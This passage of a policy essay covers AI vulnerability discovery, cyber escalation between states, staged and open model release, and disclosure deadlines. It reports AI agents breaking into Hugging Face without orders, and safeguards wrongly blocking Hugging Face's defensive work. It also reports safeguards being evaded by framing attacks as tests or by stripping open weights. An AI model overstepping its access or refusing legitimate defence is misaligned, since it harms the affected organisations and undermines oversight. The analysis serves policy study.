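The 6.9 years is RAND's average for how long a privately found flaw stayed secret, and the other times are invented. In the middle row, a state with a working exploit has a reason to use it early, because it knows it will probably lose the exploit and then have none for two years. In the last row, each exploit is just as short-lived, but the state has a working exploit more of the time than it did before AI. The pressure to use an exploit early therefore depends on whether a state can replace exploits faster than it loses them.

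Whether AI vulnerability discovery makes conflict between states more likely depends largely on how many flaws are left. As flaws become scarce, exploits stop working sooner and take longer to replace, which gives states more reason to use them while they still can. This pressure could be greatest near the end of the cleanup predicted in hopeful forecasts, when a state may have only a few exploits left and know that the next model could find the flaws they depend on.

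A state also needs more than an exploit. AI might produce a new exploit for a firewall in an hour, but learning which computer behind it controls a rival's power switches could take months. A state that has done this work stands to lose it as well as the exploit.

During a crisis, ordinary rediscovery puts little pressure on a government to use an exploit before losing it. If exploits last six months on average, the chance of losing one during a two-week standoff is about 7%. The risk is higher if the rival responds to the crisis by scanning harder, changing passwords and cutting connections. Lohn points out that attackers could then lose access just when they want to use it. A government that expects this has a reason to strike on the first day. Lohn thinks the pressure would be lower if the government were confident of getting back in within hours.

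### To disclose or to keep

The United States uses a formal procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which software flaws to keep secret. When an agency learns of a flaw that isn't public, it submits the flaw to a board of officials from the intelligence agencies, the military and civilian departments such as Commerce and the Treasury. Under rules the White House published in 2017, the board considers how many people use the product, how much damage a rival could do with the flaw, how likely others are to find it, and how useful it would be for spying or military operations. If members can't agree, they vote. Every year, the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret. The rules exempt some flaws, including those covered by agreements with foreign partners.

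Faster rediscovery strengthens the case for disclosure. Suppose keeping a flaw secret for a year brings in intelligence worth $10 million, but American organisations would lose $100 million if a rival found the flaw and used it. If the rival has a 5% chance of finding it that year, the expected loss is $5 million and the board should keep it secret. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is $20 million and the board should disclose the flaw.

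The number of flaws may be a bigger problem than deciding whether to disclose each one. The US government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, according to its first public count, including ten that it had reviewed in earlier years and presumably kept. OpenAI's 304 critical findings in the Linux kernel are almost eight times as many. Officials can't debate hundreds of flaws one at a time, so they would need general rules, such as always disclosing flaws in software that hospitals use. The procedure also covers only flaws that the government knows about, and private companies now find many flaws first.

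Since September 2021, China has required makers of software and network equipment to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. The regulations also forbid people to give details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud company for six months because the company had reported Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used program, to the American foundation that maintains the program without promptly telling the ministry.

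A government can use these reports to protect its own networks, but observers abroad worry that China's spies also see them. *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced how the reports can reach organisations linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. In 2022 Microsoft had suspected that the rule requiring these reports helped to explain a rise in zero-day attacks from China. Neither source shows how often Chinese spies have used a compulsory report to carry out an attack.

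These reports are more valuable when makers are slow to fix their products. PHP's developers took 71 days to release their October fix. If a maker covered by the Chinese rule took that long, the ministry would know about the flaw for at least 69 days before users could protect themselves. AI lengthens the ministry's list, because makers also have to report the flaws their own AI scans find.

### Blaming the wrong attacker

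A government that wants to retaliate has to know whom to blame. Investigators look at the attackers' code, servers and likely motives, and at any conversations that spies have intercepted. Lohn expects AI to make the code less useful as evidence. If Russian and Chinese hackers have the same AI write a script, the script won't help anyone tell them apart.

Suppose investigators think there is a 50% chance that a certain state carried out an attack. Finding a tool that this state uses in 80% of its attacks and other attackers use in 10% of theirs raises that chance to 89%. If other attackers start using the tool in 70% of their attacks, finding it raises the chance only to 53%. Anyone can download the Chinese open-weight models, so finding one on an attacker's server is poor evidence that China was involved.

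Hackers can also plant false clues. Russian military hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea made their malware look North Korean, and security researchers later found the forgery. AI could make such forgeries easier to produce and more convincing. But it can also help investigators compare evidence from many attacks. Servers, motives and intercepted conversations remain useful evidence even if AI wrote all the code.

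An attack on Poland's energy system shows how far investigators can get and how long it takes them. On 29 December 2025, hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, their only aim was destruction, and they struck during cold weather and snowstorms. Help Net Security's *Poland's energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026) reports that the attackers failed to interrupt the generation or distribution of energy.

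CERT Polska blamed a group called Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which The Hacker News (2026) links to Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). The security companies ESET and Dragos had blamed a different group, with moderate confidence. Particle News identifies that group as Sandworm, which Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. Both attributions point to Russia, but the responsible agency remains in dispute.

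Which agency carried out the attack matters for judging what Russia intended. Euromaidan Press' *Poland traces December cyberattacks on 30 energy sites to Russian spy agency* quotes Polish officials as saying that nobody had publicly described a destructive attack by the FSB-linked group before. If CERT Polska is right that this group was responsible, the group has started doing something new, whereas Sandworm had already cut off power in Ukraine. The extent of the attack also took months to establish, so a government that retaliated in January would have acted on an incomplete account. In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that hackers had attacked a second heat and power plant the previous December. An investigation lasting more than three months had uncovered the attack.

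Investigators have established much less about an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people. Staff detected it on 26 November 2026 and took services offline as a precaution, according to Pylas (2026), *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*. Payments continued. The department's *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*, dated 2 December, reported no evidence of lost customer data and said the online platform for Universal Credit, a major benefit, was working again.

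The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the speed and nature of the cyberattack on the British government indicated the use of AI tools, and later in the same answer said the government was "confirming" it. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that Burnham's office said only that the evidence suggested AI. The government has not said which agency assessed the role of AI. It also has not named a suspect, so the attack can't count as evidence of conflict between states.

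Proof that the attackers used AI wouldn't change that. The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports the agency as saying that the tools gave attackers no new abilities. They made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Speed and persistence used to suggest a large, well-funded organisation, but now a small gang can have both.

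Officials have suspected a hostile state of an attack by amateurs before. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into American military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but the intruders were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who helped them. Officials discovered this before their suspicion led to conflict. They might have less time to identify the intruders if hundreds of teenagers, each with an AI agent, broke in during the same week.

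Public pressure may also build before there is clear evidence of who was responsible. In December 2025 a British newspaper blamed a Chinese group for a break-in at the Foreign Office while a minister insisted that the source was unclear, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government confirms Foreign Office cyber attack* (2025).

### Intruders in power grids and nuclear systems

Even if a government knows who has broken into a network, it may not know why. Spying on a power company and preparing to cut off the electricity it supplies can look the same for years. Lohn adds that the intruders may not have decided yet which they will do. American agencies concluded in 2024 that Volt Typhoon, the group with access to US water, energy and transport networks, was preparing to disrupt them in a major crisis. China denies involvement.

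States gain access to rivals' systems in advance partly because attacks take so long to prepare. If AI made preparation fast and reliable, Lohn expects states to need this less, which would remove one cause of alarm. But AI also helps defenders find intruders, and defenders will probably search hardest during a crisis. A government could then find access that its rival gained three years earlier and think an attack is about to start.

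A mistake like this would be most dangerous in a nuclear system. James Acton, a nuclear policy researcher, examined this danger in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020). A state that finds an intruder in its nuclear command network may fear that somebody is preparing to disable its weapons. It might then disperse the weapons or ready them for launch, which its rival could take as preparation to strike first. Some satellites and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so a spy interested only in conventional forces could cause the same alarm. The United States said in 2018 that it might consider using nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command or warning systems.

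False data is another danger. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused American warning displays to show incoming Soviet missiles. Officers recognised the error because other sensors detected no missiles. Intruders who corrupted several sources at once could remove that check.

Cheap AI exploits probably make much less difference to nuclear systems than to ordinary businesses, because nuclear systems use specialised equipment and have few connections to outside networks. An autonomous agent would be more useful in an isolated network than software that needs outside instructions, but Lohn points out that it might have to run on whatever computing power it found there. Misleading the public is far easier. In October, hackers sent false warnings of nuclear attack through Ukraine's emergency apps without needing access to any nuclear system.

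### The record of restraint

So far, these fears have mostly not come true. In a 2014 study, Valeriano and Maness found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states had used cyberattacks against each other between 2001 and 2011, and that most of the attacks were minor. In a review, Lohn found that governments have mostly responded to cyberattacks with their own, and sometimes with arrests or sanctions. Albania went further in 2022, when it broke off diplomatic relations with Iran over an attack on Albanian government computers, but it did not use force. In 2019 Israel bombed a building that it said Hamas hackers were using, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

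People also seem to judge cyberattacks less harshly. In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), Kreps and Schneider surveyed Americans about hypothetical attacks and varied how the attacker had caused the damage. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack with similar effects. Lohn mentions the idea that cyberattacks work as a release valve, because they let a government respond to a provocation without killing anyone.

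But the record covers far fewer operations than AI could make possible. Suppose each serious operation has a one in 10,000 chance of starting a war. Researchers who studied 500 of them would have a 95% chance of seeing no wars. With 50 operations a year, the yearly chance of war would be 0.5%. With 5,000, it would be 39%. Even if AI made each operation half as risky, it would still be 22%.

This calculation assumes that the risk of each operation doesn't depend on how many there are. Lohn thinks people might get used to frequent attacks, which would lower the risk, or lose patience with them, which would raise it. As cyberattacks become easier, so does retaliating in kind, which might keep more disputes within cyberspace.

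Automation weakens the historical evidence more than a rise in the number of operations does. Past operations didn't escalate partly because officials chose targets and effects that they expected their rivals to tolerate, so the record is good evidence about states that choose this carefully but not about agents that act without such choices. AI agents may choose worse, especially if governments hand decisions to them for speed before they are reliable. Lohn worries that an AI trained mainly on material from the attacker's culture could misjudge how people in another country will react. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had no orders to attack anyone. If they had broken into a foreign defence ministry instead, its government would have had to decide whether to believe the break-in was an accident.

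### UN norms and a US–China channel

In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for cyberspace, and the UN General Assembly called on all states to follow them. Under the norms, states should not intentionally damage each other's critical infrastructure or knowingly let attackers operate from their territory, and they should consider all relevant information before blaming anyone. If Russia attacked the Polish heat and power plants, it broke the norm on infrastructure, but the norms provide no penalties.

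The norms also cover damage better than access. A state that breaks into a power network and waits has arguably done no damage. The norms encourage states to report vulnerabilities responsibly but don't require them to give up their stockpiles. Neither the American procedure nor the Chinese reporting rule clearly violates the norms.

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI by November and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the name President Trump prefers, while China calls it AI.

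The alert channel between the US and China was still in development on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Trump and Xi Jinping promised more cooperation on AI when they met in Shenzhen a week later, but announced no major breakthrough. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

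The planned channel would cover serious incidents involving each country's own models, so it would suit an accident like the one at Hugging Face. If American AI agents got into a Chinese network without orders, Washington could say so before Beijing had to guess. The channel is much less suited to attacks by criminals using a downloaded model, because neither government would necessarily know about them. A government that had ordered an attack would also have no reason to report it.

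A channel also works only if the other side answers and believes what it hears. After an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China declined the call.

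## What do choices about releasing models change?

Governments and AI companies can also act before any incident by deciding who gets a capable model and when. A developer can release the model to everyone, keep it to itself, or stage access by giving it first to vetted defenders and only later, or with limits, to everyone else. Full release helps attackers and defenders at the same time. Withholding the model helps neither, and the vulnerabilities it could have found remain for the next company that can find them. Staged access gives defenders a head start, but how much this helps depends on how many vulnerabilities they repair before it ends.

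### Who gets access, and for what

Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026 with about 50 organisations. Anthropic (2026) listed Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the founders. Partners run Claude Mythos Preview on their own code and fix the vulnerabilities they find. Anthropic also scans open-source projects, and six outside security firms check many of the results before maintainers hear about them.

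In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Security professionals outside the project can apply to a separate programme that lifts some safeguards on Anthropic's other models for legitimate work.

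OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, sorts users into levels. VPNCentral's *OpenAI Daybreak Aims to Find, Fix, and Verify Software Vulnerabilities Faster* lists the three that existed in May:

- the ordinary GPT-5.5, with standard safeguards, for general work;
- GPT-5.5 with "trusted access" for verified defenders, who could use it to review code, analyse malicious software and test patches;
- GPT-5.5-Cyber, in a limited preview, for specialists with permission to attack the systems they were testing.

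Both companies provide support along with their models. OpenAI's *Daybreak* promises $1 billion of subsidised access over six months to local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers. Patch the Planet, the part of Daybreak that OpenAI runs with the security company Trail of Bits, also provides engineers, who first ask a project's maintainers what help they want. The engineers then search the code with OpenAI's models. Before writing a fix, they reproduce each suspected flaw, check it against the project's documentation, remove duplicates and reassess its severity.

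One maintainer said the programme found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, even though the project had been audited the year before and countless people had since run AI tools on it. The maintainer also rated the programme's reports the best received that year. This praise appears in *From the maintainers*, a page for which Trail of Bits chose the comments, but it is consistent with complaints elsewhere about reports that nobody had checked.

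### Found, reported, fixed

The programmes have found flaws much faster than anyone has fixed them. The May figures below come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from the same dashboard, which Anthropic (2026) updates about monthly.

| Programme | Suspected or found | Reported to maintainers | Fixed |
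|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source scans, to 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Anthropic's open-source scans, to 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |
| Patch the Planet, to early October | 858 | Not given | 143 (of 263 patches written) |

The table does not cover the Glasswing partners' own software. The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, but Anthropic did not give the total number repaired.

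Most of the 37,966 are suspected flaws that no person has examined. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 94% of those to be real, though that share includes duplicates and flaws the maintainers will not fix. Between May and November, the share of reported flaws with a fix doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still without a fix tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. The figures for the two months are not perfectly comparable, because Anthropic removed many duplicates from the November totals (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

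Human capacity limits how fast flaws are both reported and fixed. Anthropic has confirmed many flaws that it hasn't had the capacity to report, and in May some maintainers asked it to report more slowly. Companies that repair their own code have fixed flaws much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's scanning product used an ordinary Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had fixed by November.

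In September, Garrity checked Anthropic's figures in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities. Anthropic claimed 421 fixes at the time, but its public ledger marked only 202 findings as fixed. Claude had rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers had already repaired 18 of the flaws before Anthropic told them. The gap in severity ratings matters most here, because a backlog of 4,460 is less alarming if half the supposedly serious flaws are not serious.

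### What a lead is worth

If defenders have a lead of L months and the number of exposed systems halves every H months, the share of those systems still exposed when the lead ends is 2^(−L/H).

| Exposed systems halve every | After a 3-month lead | After a 6-month lead | After a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 35% | 12.5% | 2% |
| 6 months | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 12 months | 84% | 71% | 50% |

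These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. Six months of fast repair removes seven-eighths of the exposure. Six months of slow repair removes less than a third, so attackers who arrive at the end of that period find most targets still vulnerable. The result depends only on the ratio of L to H, so repairing twice as fast has the same effect as doubling the lead. This matters because a developer can pay for repairs but can't control when a rival catches up.

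The lead also has to cover the time needed to find a flaw and write the fix. If that takes four of the six months, owners have two months to install the fix. Even at the fastest rate in the table, half the systems are still exposed when the lead ends, instead of an eighth.

Real repair rates look closer to the bottom row, or worse. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers fixed 532 of the flaws Anthropic had reported, or about 3.3% a month of a backlog that averaged roughly 3,000. At this pace, a backlog with no new arrivals would take 21 months to halve, and a six-month lead would end with 82% of the flaws lacking even a written fix. The estimate is crude because more than 3,000 of the reports went out without an independent check, so some are mistaken, and because Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers make quietly. Maintainers also tend to repair the worst flaws first. Anthropic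 said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but the same announcement listed patches for only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. Presumably the average covers only flaws that were already patched, which leaves out the slow cases.

Installation doesn't follow a steady half-life either. After the PHP emergency, millions of services updated within two days, and then updates slowed sharply. Suppose 70% of systems halve their exposure every two weeks and the other 30% every two years. After two months, 33% of all systems are still exposed, and after six months 25% are, so the last four months of the lead protect few additional systems. A lead therefore helps most with software such as Firefox, where the maker has a capable security team and most copies update themselves. For an old router whose manufacturer has closed, no realistic lead is long enough, and the owner would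 do better to spend the time replacing it.

### Objections to vetting

The simplest objection to vetting is that it leaves out almost everyone. Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion, while Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. Even if the number is only 200,000, the programme had reached about one in a thousand. Srinivas Mukkamala, head of the security company Securin, told SC Media that AI should be distributed like vaccines, putting safety first but not restricting access to the few who can pay. Otherwise, he said, a new divide will open.

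Anthropic answers that its partners maintain code that many others rely on. If Microsoft repairs Windows, a clinic in a poor country gets the same patch as a bank in New York. This is a good answer for shared software, but such patches don't fix the clinic's custom booking program, and they don't help a water company that has nobody to install them.

Vetting can fail even a capable organisation during an attack, when it has no time to apply for access. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face wanted AI help to analyse the attackers' code. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the safeguards on Anthropic's models misclassified this work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

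Staged access also concentrates knowledge of unfixed flaws. Anthropic and its contractors hold details of thousands of them in widely used software, which makes them an obvious target for spies. A thief could use those details without having the model. Anthropic can reply that the flaws exist whether or not it knows about them, and that a rival's model would find many of them anyway. But a developer should still search no faster than it can report, because a confirmed flaw that goes unreported adds to what a thief could take without helping anyone fix it.

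The last objection is that restrictions stop working once similar models are available for download. Semgrep, a company that makes code-scanning tools, tested GLM-5.2 on a common type of flaw in which a program fails to check whether a user may see a record. With a bare prompt, the model slightly outperformed Anthropic's coding agent, at about 17 cents per flaw found. The test covered only this type of flaw in a single run, and closed models scored highest when directed by software Semgrep had built. Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison told SC Media that restricting the best models "doesn't touch what's already sitting on a GPU somewhere". He also said that no open model then came close to Mythos at building exploits. So by the summer the restrictions mainly limited access to the ability to write exploits. This was still worth doing for a few months, and nobody running Glasswing had claimed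 the restrictions would work for much longer. Anthropic expected in June that many rivals would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

### The order that switched off two models

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that no AI developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for a general release of models like Mythos. By 12 June it was selling Fable 5, which offered the public similar ability with strict limits on cyber work, while Mythos 5 remained restricted. That evening the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for every customer.

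Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details, but that officials seemed to have learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, somebody had essentially asked the model to read a program and fix its flaws. The model found a few minor ones that were already known, and Anthropic said other public models could do the same. It argued that by this standard no company could release a new model. Anthropic had a strong interest in playing the problem down. But an honest programmer could make the request Anthropic described, so safeguards that judge requests will always either block some defenders or let some attackers through.

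The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind. After two weeks of talks, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government lifted all the restrictions on 30 June, and that it had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. SC Media reports that Anthropic had added safeguards in the meantime, and that the US cybersecurity agency soon began scanning government systems with Mythos.

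The episode shows that a government can withdraw a hosted model worldwide in an evening and restore it in under three weeks. The order was aimed at foreigners, but it also took the models away from American defenders, while open-weight models remained available.

### The case for and against open weights

Supporters of open-weight models mostly cite cost and independence. A small security team can run such a model privately, adapt it, and keep using it whatever a company or government decides. In July, 25 companies and groups including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia asked American policymakers not to restrict these models. The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans* summarises their letter, in which they concede that open weights carry distinct risks but argue that a ban would drive innovation abroad. More than 70 companies eventually signed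 it. Their central security argument is that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers have.

Opponents of open release answer that users can remove the safeguards. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to do malicious tasks and decided that publishing the model would not add substantially to existing dangers. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed have appeared since. This hardly matters for a weak model, but it would let anyone with a suitable computer use a more capable one to build exploits.

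The record of misuse doesn't settle the argument over open models. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that most documented criminal use so far has involved closed models. But the companies that run closed models can monitor their users and publish what they find, while nobody monitors a model on a criminal's own machine. CrowdStrike has linked DeepSeek's model to attacks in 14 countries. Closed models are not safe either. Mother Jones relays a report that hackers attacked about 400 Latin American financial institutions with help from several companies' models, including Anthropic's, partly by passing off the targets as harmless tests.

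Commercial interests complicate the debate. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that most of the letter's backers have business interests in open models, and that Microsoft and Google sell access to them. It also cites a report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on cheap Chinese models that undercut their own, although OpenAI had signed the letter.

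American policy has shifted as the models have become more capable. In July 2024, a Commerce Department agency advised the government to monitor open weights rather than restrict them, according to The Decoder's *U.S. government advised not to restrict open-source AI models for now*. Two years later, the White House reportedly favoured banning particular Chinese models. Such a ban would constrain American companies, including those that use the models for defence, but it would not stop a ransomware gang that already has a copy.

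Restrictions work better before a model's weights are published, and China may be starting to impose them at that stage. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the commerce ministry proposed in October to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Alibaba then unveiled its newest flagship model without publishing the weights. Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' offensive abilities before release. If this continues, closed models' lead over open ones could grow, and all past estimates of that lead would be too short.

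Developers may not be able to remove much of a model's offensive ability, though. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that deleting examples of exploits from the training data leaves the general skill of reasoning about programs, which a model can use to work out new exploits. Mythos Preview is evidence for this, since it acquired its abilities without special training. They propose building strong attacking agents, confining them to audited test networks, and using what the agents learn to train versions that only defend. That leaves the same problem unsolved, because a criminal might be able to retrain a defensive version to attack.

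The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, wants the United States to produce more open models. Its paper *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that companies release capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent tests of the risks, in exchange for legal permission to cooperate on security. The tests would have to measure what a model can do with its safeguards removed, because attackers will use that version.

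### Deadlines when secrets last days

Release decisions determine who can find flaws. Disclosure deadlines determine how long a software maker has before the details become public, and they are based on the assumption that a reported flaw will stay secret for months. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a researcher who reported a flaw in an online shop and learned he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. In another case, a researcher agreed on a five-day embargo with Linux distributors, but others who had found the same kind of flaw broke the embargo within hours.

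If attackers take m days on average to find a flaw, and their chance of finding it is the same each day until they do, the probability that they have found it by day T is 1 − e^(−T/m).

| Average time until attackers find it | By day 7 | By day 30 | By day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 days | 0.7% | 3% | 9% |
| 60 days | 11% | 39% | 78% |
| 5 days | 75% | Over 99% | Almost certain |

In the first row, a 90-day deadline adds little risk and gives the maker time to do careful work. In the second, cutting the deadline to 30 days halves the chance that attackers find the flaw before it is fixed, provided the maker finishes in 30 days. If the maker needs 80 days, the details become public 50 days before the fix. In the third row, no deadline is short enough, so the maker needs a protection it can apply the same day, such as switching off the vulnerable feature.

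Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in other companies' products, changed its rules in November. It used to allow 90 days for a fix and another 30 for users to install it. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that the team has dropped the extra 30 days and will cut the deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. The team reasons that attackers can learn a flaw's location from the patch, so withholding details after a patch is released gives users a false sense of safety. It is shortening the deadline in stages because software makers warned that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws, and that they might fix Project Zero's findings before more serious ones.

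From January 2027, Anthropic will give developers 30 days to fix serious flaws and 45 days to fix others before disclosing them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. It will still wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full details, and it will negotiate longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. Project Zero objects to setting deadlines by severity because, as it rightly says, serious flaws are no easier for attackers to find than minor ones. But serious flaws do more harm once attackers find them, so Anthropic's distinction seems reasonable.

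Neither policy provides more programmers to fix flaws. PHP's developers took 71 days to finish their emergency fix and would have missed a 30-day deadline by about six weeks. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, expects maintainers to "burn out and give up". Anthropic seems to have met this problem already, because in the same announcement it gave maintainers 30 extra days on serious flaws that had passed the old deadline. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets no fixed deadline by default, but OpenAI chose that policy before rediscovery became so common. A 30-day deadline is fair for a large company that can update its customers' software automatically, but for a volunteer project it makes sense only if the report comes with a tested fix.

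### Would slower development help?

Some people would rather delay the next model than manage its release. Amodei's September essay called for slower development partly because of cyberattacks. The effect depends on who slows down. Suppose defenders have a six-month lead and the share of systems still exposed halves every six months, so that half are exposed when attackers catch up. If every developer pauses for three months, the lead grows to nine months and the exposed share falls to 35%. If only the leading company pauses, its rivals use the three months to catch up, so defenders have only a three-month lead with the next model and the exposed share rises to 71%.

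A general pause would help most with the slow stages of repair, because it would give system owners time to install patches for the flaws that today's models have found. Flaws that only a better model can find would remain when development resumed, and defenders would then need another head start. A pause also requires developers in rival countries to trust that the others have stopped.

### What nobody can take back

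Some of these choices leave room for a mistake.

| Choice | What can change later | What can't |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a model through the company's own servers | The company can limit or withdraw access within hours | Users keep the flaws and exploits they have already found |
| Withhold a model | The company can release it at any time | Defenders don't get back the months of repair |
| Publish a model's weights | The company can stop publishing later models | Every existing copy keeps working |
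| Publish a flaw's details | The finder can set longer deadlines for future flaws | Attackers keep what they have read |
| Pause development | Developers can resume | A company that paused alone may have lost its lead |

Developers therefore have a good reason to delay publishing a model's weights when they aren't sure how dangerous it is, because they can still publish later but can't withdraw the weights once they are out. The delay hurts defenders outside the vetted group, who have to wait for the model. It also has to be long enough for defenders to make use of it. At the rate open-source maintainers have been working through Anthropic's reports, they would have fixed about 1.5% of the backlog during Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3.

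## Can software be built that leaves attackers little to find?

Defenders would depend less on head starts if programs had few flaws to begin with. Four approaches could bring that closer.

| Approach | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning code before release | Flaws that today's tools can find | Flaws that only a later model will find |
| Automatic repair | Much of the wait between a report and a patch | Wrong patches, and owners who don't install the right ones |
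| Memory-safe languages | Nearly all errors in which a program uses the wrong part of memory | Mistakes in the program's logic |
| Formal verification | Every violation of the property proved | Everything the property doesn't mention |

### Scanning and repair

A developer can have AI examine every change before it joins the main program, so that fewer flaws ever reach customers.

The difficulty with scanning every code change for security flaws is false alarms. Suppose programmers make 10,000 changes a year and 50 of them add a flaw. A scanner that catches 80% of the flaws and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless changes raises 40 real alarms and 199 false ones. Programmers who get five false alarms for every real one may stop reading the reports. If the scanner has to trigger each flaw before reporting it, and this cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, only about ten false alarms remain. In both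 cases the scanner misses ten flaws, which reach customers, and the developer has to scan the old code again whenever a better model appears.

In its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, the US military's research agency, DARPA, tested whether AI systems could both find and repair software flaws. Seven teams built systems that worked without human help on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. Some tasks covered a whole program and others only a recent change, as a scan before release would. A patch counted if it blocked the attack and the program still passed its normal tests.

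The systems found 54 planted flaws, about 80% of the total, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. They repaired 43 of the 54. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11 of them. These totals combine all seven systems, so a company using only one would probably find and fix fewer. The average task cost about $152.

A patch can pass its tests and still be wrong. At the clinic, a patch might limit the length of surnames entered through the online form but not those entered by a receptionist. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) looked for such cases among AI repairs to ordinary bugs. Of the repairs that passed the benchmark's tests, 29.6% made the program behave differently from the human programmers' version. The researchers inspected some of these differing repairs and judged 28.6% of them to be certainly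 wrong, which implies that about one in twelve passing repairs was wrong.

Security flaws seem harder for AI to fix than ordinary bugs. The best published scores that Zhuo and colleagues listed in February 2026 were 78.8% on that benchmark of ordinary bugs and 22.3% on one of security flaws. Those scores predate this year's much stronger models, but a model that finds more flaws may not be as good at fixing them. In his April essay for Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier doubted that AI would patch flaws as easily as it finds them, because a patch requires broader testing and understanding of the program. He suggested trying each patch on an AI-generated copy of the customer's system.

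Google has used its repair agent, CodeMender, cautiously. In its first six months, the agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, and people reviewed every one before submission. Human review slows the work, but installing fixes automatically would be risky with an error rate anywhere near one in twelve, since a single bad update caused the 2024 CrowdStrike outage.

### Languages that prevent memory errors

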